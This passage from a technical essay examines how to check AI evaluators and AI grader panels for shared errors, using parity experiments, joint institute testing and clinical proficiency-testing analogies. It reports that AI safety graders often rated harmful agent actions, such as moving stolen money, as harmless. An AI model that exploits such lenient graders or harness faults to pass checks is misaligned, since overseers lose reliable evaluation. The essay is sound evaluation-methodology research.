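On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores agreed for each model. The instructions call for random sampling, so perfect agreement was unlikely. If a model has probability $p$ of getting a question right in one run, two independent runs agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 92% when $p$ is about 4% or 96%. The published records also kept one answer per question while the rerun kept five, so the two measured slightly different things. A few smaller disagreements, mostly for Pythia, remain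 unexplained.

Comparing total scores would have missed much of this, because two evaluators can get the same total on different questions, and a low total for Pythia on a hard reasoning test wouldn't look suspicious. The organiser of a proficiency test checks that the sample bottles are alike before posting them. The equivalent for AI evaluators is to compare codes for the prompts the model received, with the harness's templates filled in.

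Harbor, the framework that CAIS used for its coding tests, faces a related problem because its developers copy other people's benchmarks into it. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe converting more than 80 benchmarks, each with its own "adapter". To check an adapter, they run "parity experiments", in which the same agent and model attempt the original benchmark and the Harbor version several times with matching settings, and they report the mean and standard error for both. A bot, a junior reviewer and a senior reviewer also inspect each adapter.

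This compares two methods, with the original benchmark as the reference. It can catch errors in the conversion but not faults in the original, because a faithful copy reproduces them. For instance, one SWE-bench Pro task in Harbor still requires log messages in a format that is not in the instructions.

Showing parity also requires enough runs. If both versions score 60% with a standard error of 4 points, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points, and the true scores could be 11 points apart. A parity report should therefore give both averages and the largest difference the experiment could have missed.

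The checks missed some conversion faults. Shi and colleagues later had people review difficult tasks from across the collection, and four of those tasks came from the GAIA2 benchmark. On all four, the adapter never triggered the simulated events that the grader was waiting for, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did.

### The government institutes' joint exercises

The nearest thing to official interlaboratory comparison in frontier AI is three joint exercises by the international network of government AI institutes. The first, in November 2024, was the pilot by the US, UK and Singapore institutes that tested a model on both Inspect and Moonshot. The second, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and conversations in several languages, with one AI model grading the conversations. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents.

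*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third exercise, which had two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two unnamed models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. A larger closed model (Model C) and a smaller open one (Model D) graded the results. Singapore ran the main tests on Moonshot, while the other institutes translated the tasks and graded the agents' work in their own languages.

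People and AI graders disagreed about whether the agent had behaved safely in 15% to 36% of cases for Model C, depending on the language, and in 23% to 41% for Model D. With about 300 cases per language, the margin of error is around 5 points, so the differences between languages are too large to be chance. The breakdown for two of the languages shows a wider range:

| Language | Fraud, Model C | Fraud, Model D | Leaks, Model C | Leaks, Model D |
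|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10% | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| Hindi | 27% | 44% | 25% | 52% |

On the Hindi leak tasks, Model D disagreed with the human graders more often than it agreed. Its developer lists English as its only supported language, which may explain the result.

The AI graders were usually too lenient. In one case, an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the graders classified the task as harmless. In another, the grader noted that the agent had started the harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. In Mandarin, however, both AI graders were stricter than the human graders. In Farsi, Model D was mostly too lenient about fraud and slightly too strict about leaks.

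The human grades are an imperfect standard, too. Graders disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some were more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to assess. Different people graded each language, so differences between graders could explain part of the gap between French and Hindi.

The UK institute led the cybersecurity part. With the EU AI Office and Australia, it tested two open models, E and F, on two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and Intercode. The three ran a common baseline to make sure their set-ups matched, then divided up the settings to vary. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with the analysis.

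Most changes, such as removing a tool, rewording the agent's prompt or doubling the token limit, had no clear effect on success. But raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, from the lowest to the highest value reduced Model E's average score on Intercode by 39%. It hardly affected Model F. (The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, but the detailed analysis points to E.) A likely reason is that F's default settings also excluded improbable words and E's did not, so the same temperature allowed much more randomness in E. Two institutes that agreed only on the temperature could therefore have tested the same model under quite different conditions.

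Seah and colleagues report that the institutes also found faults in the test environment by searching and reading the records of what the agents did. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Both models failed all ten attempts at one Intercode task, and at least one attempt failed because the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. The instructions for another task gave the file name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

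The table compares the third exercise with a proficiency test:

| Element | Fraud and leaks | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Identical items | Same tasks, in translation | Same tasks and environment |
| Independent measurement | Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes mostly graded different languages | Three institutes ran tests, but varied different settings |
| Assigned value | Human grades, for judging the AI graders | None |
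| Score | Disagreement rate of each AI grader | None |
| Follow-up | Advice for later exercises | Advice for later exercises |

The exercise was something like a proficiency test for the AI graders but not for the institutes, so it could not have shown, for example, that Australia's evaluator gives scores 8 points higher than the UK's. Its stated purpose was to learn about methods, and the series has done that. After the second exercise, the institutes asked that human graders not see the AI graders' verdicts, which might influence them. The third exercise made this change and added a second AI grader.

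There seems to have been no fourth exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a November study that coded each institute's role in the three exercises, found no later published one. It also notes that the United States didn't take part in the third, although the other institutes used the US institute's Cybench set-up.

The network could run a proficiency test with material it already has. Singapore graded about 300 agent runs in English, and Australia, Japan and South Korea checked those grades. If the network sent the stored runs to every institute, each could grade them with its usual AI grader before seeing anyone else's results, without rerunning any agents. The organiser would need to set aside cases that the human graders couldn't settle, such as the one about the doctor, because an institute shouldn't get a bad score for taking either side.

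## Detecting an error that all evaluators share

When five of six evaluators used the same faulty harness, the organiser could identify the fault only by comparing their scores with a value from outside the group. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove more generally, in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, that the size of an error shared by all graders can't be determined from their scores alone, however many graders there are.

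### Two graders and three answers

The earlier argument about a single evaluator moved a constant from its bias to the systems' true abilities. Afrin and Shihab's proof covers any number of graders, and errors that differ from one answer to the next. They write grader $j$'s score for answer $a$ to a given prompt as

$$r_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a)$$

where $q(a)$ is the answer's true quality, $b_j$ is the grader's average error on this prompt, and $e_j(a)$ is the rest of its error, which averages zero over the possible answers. Now take any function $h(a)$ that also averages zero, add it to the true quality, and subtract it from every grader's error:

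$$\big(q(a)+h(a)\big) + b_j + \big(e_j(a)-h(a)\big) = r_j(a)$$

The scores haven't changed. Here is an example with two graders, with $b_j=0$ and $h = -3, 0, +3$:

| Answer | Scores | True quality, case 1 | Errors, case 1 | True quality, case 2 | Errors, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 and 7 | 8 | +1 and −1 | 5 | +4 and +2 |
| B | 5 and 6 | 6 | −1 and 0 | 6 | −1 and 0 |
| C | 4 and 5 | 4 | 0 and +1 | 7 | −3 and −2 |

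In case 1, both graders rank the answers correctly. In case 2, both rank them exactly backwards, perhaps because A is long and confident and C is short. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which case is real.

Checking how well the graders agree doesn't reveal an error they share, because subtracting one grader's score from the other's removes that error along with the true quality. The differences are 2, −1 and −1 in both cases.

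Good agreement can even accompany worse accuracy. Suppose each grader's error is a shared part $c$ plus an independent part $u_j$ of its own, and measure disagreement by the average squared distance of the scores from the panel's mean. With $J$ graders,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

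Compare two panels of four graders. Every grader in both panels has an error variance of 1, so the graders are equally accurate individually.

| | Mostly shared errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variance, Var(*c*) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Individual variance, Var(*u*) | 0.2 | 1 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Error variance of the panel's mean | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Choosing the panel with less disagreement would more than triple the error variance. Disagreement still helps evaluators find ambiguous cases and mistakes that only one grader makes.

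### Choosing the highest score

Shared errors matter more when someone uses the scores to choose. Suppose a developer generates $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. The winner will often be an answer that the graders overrate. Afrin and Shihab assume that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$, where $v$ refers to the panel's average error. Then

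$$\text{expected overstatement of the winner} \le \bar b + \sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

The average offset $\bar b$ raises every candidate's score equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. In expectation, the chosen answer falls short of the best of the $K$ answers in quality by at most $2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$.

With 32 candidates and no offset, the limit on overstatement is 2.43 points for the panel with mostly shared errors and 1.3 for the panel with independent errors. Adding graders of the same kind would bring the second limit down towards zero, but would lower the first only to 2.35, however many were added.

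These are upper limits, and the actual effects can be much smaller. In 120 simulated settings, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12%.

Afrin and Shihab also had five AI graders choose among 32 answers that a very small model had written for each of 120 GSM8K problems. For about 37% of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct, but the answer the panel chose was correct for only 10%. That was still 2.8 percentage points better than the average single grader. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average.

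The theorem is about answers to a prompt, but a developer makes the same kind of choice by testing 32 versions of a model on one harness and releasing the top scorer. The released version's score will tend to be too high, partly because of whatever the harness overrates.

### The two-anchor correction

To measure shared error, an evaluator needs an outside estimate of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. An anchor might be an expert's grade or an exact check of the answer. But anchors can also be wrong. If an anchor's value is $q+\eta$, each grader's apparent error is $e_j-\eta$. Every grader's apparent error includes the same $\eta$, so noise in the anchor looks exactly like an error the graders share. For the panel with a true error variance of 0.85, an anchor with an independent error variance of 0.5 would give an estimate of 1.35.

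Two anchors can solve this. Let $e$ be the panel's average error, and multiply the apparent error against one anchor by the apparent error against the other. If all the errors average zero, the average product is

$$E[(e-\eta_1)(e-\eta_2)] = \mathrm{Var}(e) - E[e\eta_1] - E[e\eta_2] + E[\eta_1\eta_2]$$

If the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the graders' errors, the last three terms are zero and the estimate is the correct value, 0.85.

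The correction fails if the anchors make the same mistakes as the graders. Suppose each anchor repeats half of each panel error, plus some independent noise. The estimate is then $0.25 \times 0.85 = 0.21$, so the panel looks four times better than it is. An evaluator who used two more AI models as anchors could easily get this result. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate AI grader.

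Good anchors are hard to find for open-ended work. Afrin and Shihab compared two AI anchors from different model families. The anchors' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one anchor must have been inaccurate there.

The method also needs a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a guaranteed upper limit on the panel's error variance and tested it on 80 pairs of answers to real maths problems. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, which made the guarantee useless. They calculate that shrinking the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. So far the correction has worked only in simulations.

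### Counting shared contradictions

Logic can also provide outside information. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give two models pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has accepted a false statement. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false statement. Counting these cases doesn't require knowing which statement is false.

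Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true statement. These six shared contradictions prove a shared error rate of at least 6%, though the actual rate is 10%.

In the other four pairs, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this error a flip, and it produces no contradiction. The τ²-Bench grader with the wrong flight total makes the same kind of error, so two laboratories using it would agree perfectly and never contradict themselves. Without labels or further assumptions, no method can do better than the count, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a pair turns a shared flip into a shared correct answer without changing the models' verdicts.

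Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models. Many of the models tend to answer yes, which inflates the number of contradictions, so the researchers also calculated results with a stricter threshold for accepting a statement. On three sets of questions, 8% to 37% of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The contradictions alone established lower bounds of 2% to 11% on these rates.

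A high count of contradictions is therefore strong evidence of shared error. A low count is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model trained to give consistent answers will rarely contradict itself, however often it is wrong. The count also depends on the pairs being real opposites, and in practice people have to write them.

### Reference materials and commutability

Clinical laboratories use certified reference materials, which are samples whose content a specialist institute has measured very accurately, with a stated uncertainty. A laboratory can use them to check a reference method, which is slow but highly accurate, and then use that method to set target values for other samples. *Development and application of a high accuracy method for measuring Pb in blood* describes a method whose results for three certified materials fell within the certified ranges. The researchers then used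 it to set target values for samples in a quality-assessment scheme, and two laboratories failed at low lead concentrations.

Buchta, Marrington and colleagues explain in *Behind the scenes of EQA* that a scheme can check accuracy only if it has both target values set by a reference method and commutable samples. Instruments respond to a commutable sample as they would to a real patient's sample with the same content. Organisers often send out modified samples, and an instrument may misread those but read patients' blood correctly, or the other way round. A scheme that compares each laboratory with other users of the same method checks only whether its results agree with theirs.

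Cao, Rej and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-based proficiency testing for estradiol measurements*, measured how much laboratories' pass rates depend on the target used for scoring. In the study, 76 laboratories in New York State measured the hormone estradiol in unaltered blood serum from five donors. Between 59% and 87% of them, depending on the acceptance limit, would have passed against target values that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set with a reference method. When Cao and colleagues scored the same results against the average for each laboratory's own type of instrument, over 95% passed.

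On the two samples with the least estradiol, all nine common instrument types had an average bias outside the CDC's 12.5% limit. One laboratory reported 138 units for a sample that contained 28.4. The usual scoring hid these errors, even though accuracy at low levels matters for patients such as men, children and women after menopause. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that testing with unaltered samples is relatively expensive, and suggest that a small group of volunteer laboratories could do it for each instrument type.

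### The LeadCare blood-lead tests

In May 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned laboratories not to use LeadCare analysers, made by Magellan Diagnostics, on blood from a vein, because the results could be too low. The FDA's *Safety Issue on Magellan Diagnostics LeadCare Testing Systems* attributes part of the problem to the rubber stoppers of certain blood-collection tubes. The stoppers contained thiuram, a chemical that released gases into the sample. The gases bound to the lead and made it hard for the analysers to detect. The FDA had no evidence that the two main laboratory methods, mass spectrometry and atomic absorption, had the same problem.

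All four LeadCare models were affected, so one fault reached many laboratories. Minnesota found 59 laboratories with LeadCare instruments and 26,491 people who met the criteria for a new test (Mason, Ortiz and colleagues, 2019, *Response to the U.S. FDA LeadCare Testing Systems Recall*). By the following April, 4,867 of them (18%) had taken one. Of these, 80 had at least one high result, and further testing had confirmed 39. The original errors may have been more common than these results suggest, since a new test can't show how much lead was in someone's blood years earlier.

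Some doctors had also been getting confirmatory tests that weren't independent. Connecticut's health department found that certain "reference labs" were confirming screening results on larger LeadCare models without the doctors' knowledge. In January 2016, over a year before the recall, the department had told doctors and hospital laboratories that LeadCare results from venous blood didn't count as confirmation. After the recall, it worked with hospitals to compare LeadCare with more complex methods on the same samples. When LeadCare read above 5 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL), the level at which the CDC then recommended public health action, its results ranged from 28 µg/dL too low to 4.3 µg/dL too high.

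It isn't clear whether proficiency testing gave any warning. *FDA, CDC warn certain lead tests may produce too-low results* (Associated Press, 2017) reports that the FDA believed the problem might date back to 2014 but learned its scope only in March 2017, from data Magellan supplied for the review of a new product. The company later agreed to plead guilty to federal charges and pay $42 million for concealing the malfunction. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts said the malfunction had potentially affected tens of thousands of patients.

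Proficiency tests could have missed the fault for two reasons. The CDC's *Potential for Falsely Low Blood Lead Test Results from LeadCare® Analyzers* (2017) gives the acceptance limit at the time as 4 µg/dL or 10%, whichever was greater. A laboratory could report 4.5 µg/dL for a sample that contained 8 and still pass, although a child with a reported level of 4.5 would have fallen below the CDC's action level. Also, a test sample that never touched an affected stopper would not have contained the gases, so LeadCare would probably have read it correctly.

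The same applies to the control samples that laboratories run to check a test kit. *Prevalence of elevated blood lead levels and risk factors among children*, a survey in the Indian city of Patna, used a portable analyser that works on the same principle as LeadCare. Its controls were lead salt in a buffered solution with added protein. A control like this can detect a faulty kit. In 2021, Magellan recalled some LeadCare kits after their controls gave low readings, according to the trade magazine CLP. But a control like this can't detect a fault that comes from the tube used to collect the blood.

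Rechecking patients' own samples with a different method can detect both. During a lead-poisoning emergency in Nigeria, the CDC used mass spectrometry to recheck 120 clinical samples from a field laboratory that used LeadCare II. *Description of 3,180 Courses of Chelation with Dimercaptosuccinic Acid in Children* (2014) reports that LeadCare read 4.0 µg/dL lower on average, though individual differences varied widely in both directions. Many of the children had severe poisoning, and the study doesn't give a cause, so this may not be the fault behind the 2017 recall. Still, 120 patient samples and a second method were enough to find an average bias.

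### Known-answer checks for AI evaluators

An AI evaluator can run similar checks with outputs or systems whose correct results somebody has established independently.

| Check | Expected result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known-correct solutions | All pass | Tests that reject other correct solutions |
| Known-wrong solutions, including planted faults | All fail | Kinds of mistake that nobody included |
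| An agent that does nothing | Whatever score inaction deserves | Correct work that the grader rejects |
| A model with a known deficit | A lower score, by a known amount | An equal shift in every score |
| Judgment by another method | The same verdicts | Errors that both methods share |

The easiest check is to run each reference solution against its own tests, as June Kim did with DeepSWE. This finds broken set-ups, but a pass is weak evidence that the tests are fair. Every reference solution in METR's sample of SWE-bench Verified passes, yet OpenAI's audit found many tests in that benchmark that reject correct patches. In clinical terms, these reference solutions aren't commutable, meaning that the tests don't treat them the same way as the solutions they are meant to represent. For instance, the reference solution for Pylint contains the function that the tests import, but a model's correct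 fix may not. Correct solutions that several people write from the instructions alone would be better controls.

To get known-wrong solutions, an evaluator can collect real failures or plant an error in correct work, as Ospanov and colleagues did with olympiad proofs. If a grader rejects all 50 wrong solutions in a sample, its false-pass rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1%, it would have to reject all of about 300. These limits apply only to mistakes like the ones in the sample, so a grader that catches every planted arithmetic slip may still accept a proof that assumes its conclusion.

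An agent that does nothing should score zero on a coding benchmark, and any points it gets are false passes. The right score is less obvious on a safety test, because an agent that never responds will never help with a fraud and may look perfectly safe. So the evaluator has to decide in advance what score an inactive agent should get on each task.

An evaluator can measure how much the grader shrinks real differences by adding a known number of wrong answers. Suppose the evaluator has 100 stored answers that experts have confirmed are correct, and replaces 20 of them with answers the experts have confirmed are wrong. The true pass rate falls by 20 points, and by the earlier formula the observed rate falls by $20\,(1-FN-FP)$ points. If the observed rate falls by 13.5 points, the factor $1-FN-FP$ is 0.675, the same as in the SWE-Bench Pro illustration.

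The evaluator can also handicap an agent by withholding something essential. An agent that never sees the problem description should solve almost nothing. If it passes many tasks, it has probably memorised the solutions or found them in the test environment.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

In a March 2026 study, METR used another method to judge solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Most of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch and, if not, why. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI.

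The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged these patches, so they served as known-correct cases for checking the maintainers' judgments, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points below the benchmark's (standard error 2.7), and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons:

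| Model | According to the tests | According to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length. But every model had a longer horizon when judged by the tests than by the maintainers, which is consistent with a shared error. There also seem to be pairing errors. GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions, and METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

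Whether this counts as an error in the benchmark depends on what a pass should mean. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and those are false passes by any standard. They rejected others for poor style, which the tests were not meant to measure. A company that wants to know whether a model can fix bugs should care mainly about the first kind of rejection, but one that wants to merge the model's code unedited should care about both.

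The adjustment adds uncertainty that METR's intervals leave out. With 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, so an adjusted score of 50% could be from 42% to 62%. The adjustment also assumes that the maintainers' inconsistency affects human and AI patches in the same proportion.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches for 27 issues, and they would have accepted a patch for only one issue. That is reassuring, but the sample wasn't random, and the 95% interval for the share of issues with an acceptable patch extends to about 19%. The result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's finding that at least 16% of the benchmark's problems are faulty.

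METR lists other limits. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some human patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models can't write code that maintainers would merge. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

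### How reference items go out of date

Unlike a bottle of reference blood, which stays useful as long as its contents are stable, an AI reference item can become invalid even if nobody changes it. If a known-correct solution is public, models may learn it in training, and then passing that task no longer shows ability. The surrounding software can also change, which may be why four of DeepSWE's reference solutions failed in Kim's check. Human standards can change too. METR notes that maintainers may come to expect different things as AI agents write and review more of their code.

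Known-wrong solutions become less useful for testing a grader as models improve, because newer models' mistakes are harder to spot. A grader that rejects every wrong solution from a 2024 model may accept many from a current one, so testing it on old solutions can underestimate its false-pass rate, even if those solutions have been kept secret.

Laboratories test commutability by using two methods on both the controls and real samples. An evaluator can use much the same test to check whether its reference items still represent what the grader has to judge. Experts and the usual grader would each judge the reference items and a random sample of current outputs. If they disagree on 3% of the reference items but 20% of the current outputs, the reference items are no longer representative, and the evaluator should draw new ones from the outputs the experts have just labelled. The old items are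 still useful for checking whether the grader itself has changed.

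## How much redundancy AI evaluation needs

Reference items cost money and go out of date, so many evaluators instead run several graders and check whether they agree. The more often the graders make the same mistakes, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that a grade is correct.

### The effective number of evaluators

Suppose $k$ evaluators score the same thing, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $r$. By the same derivation as for the twenty unfit systems, their summed errors have variance $k\sigma^2[1+(k-1)r]$. Averaging divides this by $k^2$:

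$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,[1+(k-1)r] = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

The average of $k_{\text{eff}}$ independent evaluators would have variance $\sigma^2/k_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the formula that the statistician Leslie Kish used for survey samples:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $1/r$ and never exceeds it.

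| Evaluators | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.2$ | $r=0.4$ | $r=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 21 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The correlation here is measured across items, so it ignores any error that is the same on every item. If all the graders give every proof one point too many, $k_{\text{eff}}$ can be high and the average will still be a point too high.

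### Nine graders worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled each item, and counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label. On a fourth dataset, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two answers, and Kohli scored them against the dataset's own answer key.

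| Dataset | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Best single model | Prediction for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel barely beat its best member on MNLI and lost to it on the other three. But an evaluator can't tell which member is best without correct labels, so when there are none, the fairer comparison is with an average member. On MNLI, the average member was right 67.5% of the time, and the panel scored 4.5 points higher.

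All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Kohli's figures imply that they gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that the failure is visible when the models split but hidden when they all give the same wrong answer. A pass-or-fail verdict has only one wrong answer, so graders that are all wrong always agree.

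Changing the prompt or the sampling randomness made almost no difference to the correlation, and asking the models to reason first raised it to 0.456. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either, since pairs from the same company were only slightly more correlated than other pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation (0.60). When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the effective number fell to 1.93. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent prediction, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a plain vote on another.

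### Ambiguous items and wrong labels

Some of this correlation may not come from shared mistakes, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. If 51 people choose one label and 49 choose another, nine models that all choose the second are counted as sharing an error, even though their answer is reasonable.

Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the human answers to each item. These panels were worth 5.8 independent votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The draws for each item are independent, so any correlation between them comes from some items being harder than others. By Kish's formula, that correlation, $r$, is 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16 respectively. If item difficulty adds about as much to the models' correlations, it accounts for a fifth of the correlation on MNLI and half on AlphaNLI. As a rough correction, subtracting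 it would raise the nine models' effective number of votes to between 2.6 and 3.9.

Kohli takes the higher human figures as a sign that the problem is specific to AI models. I don't think the comparison can show this, because the right answer is defined as whatever most of the people chose, so a mistake that most of them share counts as correct.

Wrong labels, like noise in an anchor, can look like shared error, and the effect can be large. Suppose nine graders judge pass or fail, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are fully independent. Suppose also that a share $\ell$ of the reference labels is wrong. With $a$ for the graders' true error rate and $m = a(1-\ell) + (1-a)\ell$ for their apparent one, the apparent correlation is

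$$r = \frac{\ell(1-\ell)(1-2a)^2}{m(1-m)}$$

When $a$ and $\ell$ are both 10%, $r$ is 0.39 and the effective number of graders is 2.18. This matches Kohli's headline result, even though the true effective number in this case is nine, the same as the actual number of graders.

Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main explanation for Kohli's results. In the invented case, each grader agrees with the faulty labels 82% of the time and the majority vote agrees 90% of the time, so the panel clearly beats every member, which Kohli's panels did not do. Wrong labels may still have inflated the gap between the panels' accuracy and the prediction for independent graders. For the invented graders, a prediction that trusted the labels would be about 99%, which would suggest a 9-point loss from correlation even though their errors are uncorrelated.

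The correlation was also high on the 179 MNLI items with at least 80% human agreement, where the nine models were worth 2.67 votes. So the models do share errors, though 2.18 probably overstates how much. None of the models is among the best available now. Newer models may have different correlations, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so there is little reason to expect lower correlations.

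### Other panels

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effective number of graders, but its panel performed better. Its 21 graders, made from seven models with three prompts each, checked whether the text of 12,726 product listings supported a stated attribute, such as a colour. The mean error correlation was 0.36, which makes the 21 graders equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Yet no single grader beat the majority vote, which was right 95.0% of the time.

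That accuracy is somewhat overstated. The team accepted a label without human review whenever the majority matched the label assigned by the data-generating program, which happened for 89% of the listings. An expert checked 400 of those cases and overturned 12. Allowing for such errors lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The correlation is affected too, because a mistake that the graders share with the program counts as a correct answer.

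The effective number measures how much averaging reduces error, but it doesn't account for differences in quality between panel members. A panel beats its best member only if the others are nearly as good. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested every group of three among 15 models of mixed quality. On a hard test, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member. When Chen used only models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best one by about 2.7 points.

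Using different prompts adds less variety to a group of graders than using different models. In *SynthAVE*, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

Running one model repeatedly adds even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open-weight models 529 questions requiring rough numerical estimates and collected 2.5 million answers. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been independent and centred on the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, so 30 would be equivalent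 to 1.65 independent answers.

Mistakes in the answer key don't explain the shared error. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong key, and removing those changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Letting the models debate reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged, so their closer agreement was not a sign of greater accuracy. The study tested small models answering questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to large models used as graders.

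A panel is more useful against a fault in one grader. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) describes graders whose malformed output a harness records as all zeros. This happened on up to 33% of prompts for the smallest of the 13 models in the study. If three graders give 8, 8 and 0, the mean is 5.3 but the median is 8. The paper's method uses the geometric median, which extends the ordinary median to graders that score several qualities at once. It is the point with the smallest total distance to the graders' scores. When the team deliberately corrupted 30% of the scores, three small models combined this way had lower error than a single model 18 times their total size.

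The geometric median fails once half the graders are badly wrong, as the consensus value did when most laboratories used the faulty harness. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between their graders' failures, so half of the graders failing together is more likely than it would be if they failed independently.

### The chance that every evaluator fails

For two evaluators with false-pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the correlation does determine how often both wrongly pass the same system:

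$$P(\text{both}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two evaluators each err 5% of the time and their errors have a correlation of $r=0.4$, both err together 2.2% of the time. Halving the correlation lowers this to 1.2%, and halving the error rates instead lowers it to 1.0%, so improving accuracy can help as much as reducing correlation. Gorbett and colleagues found this in practice when they read two models' judgments from their internal activations. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but the rate rose slightly.

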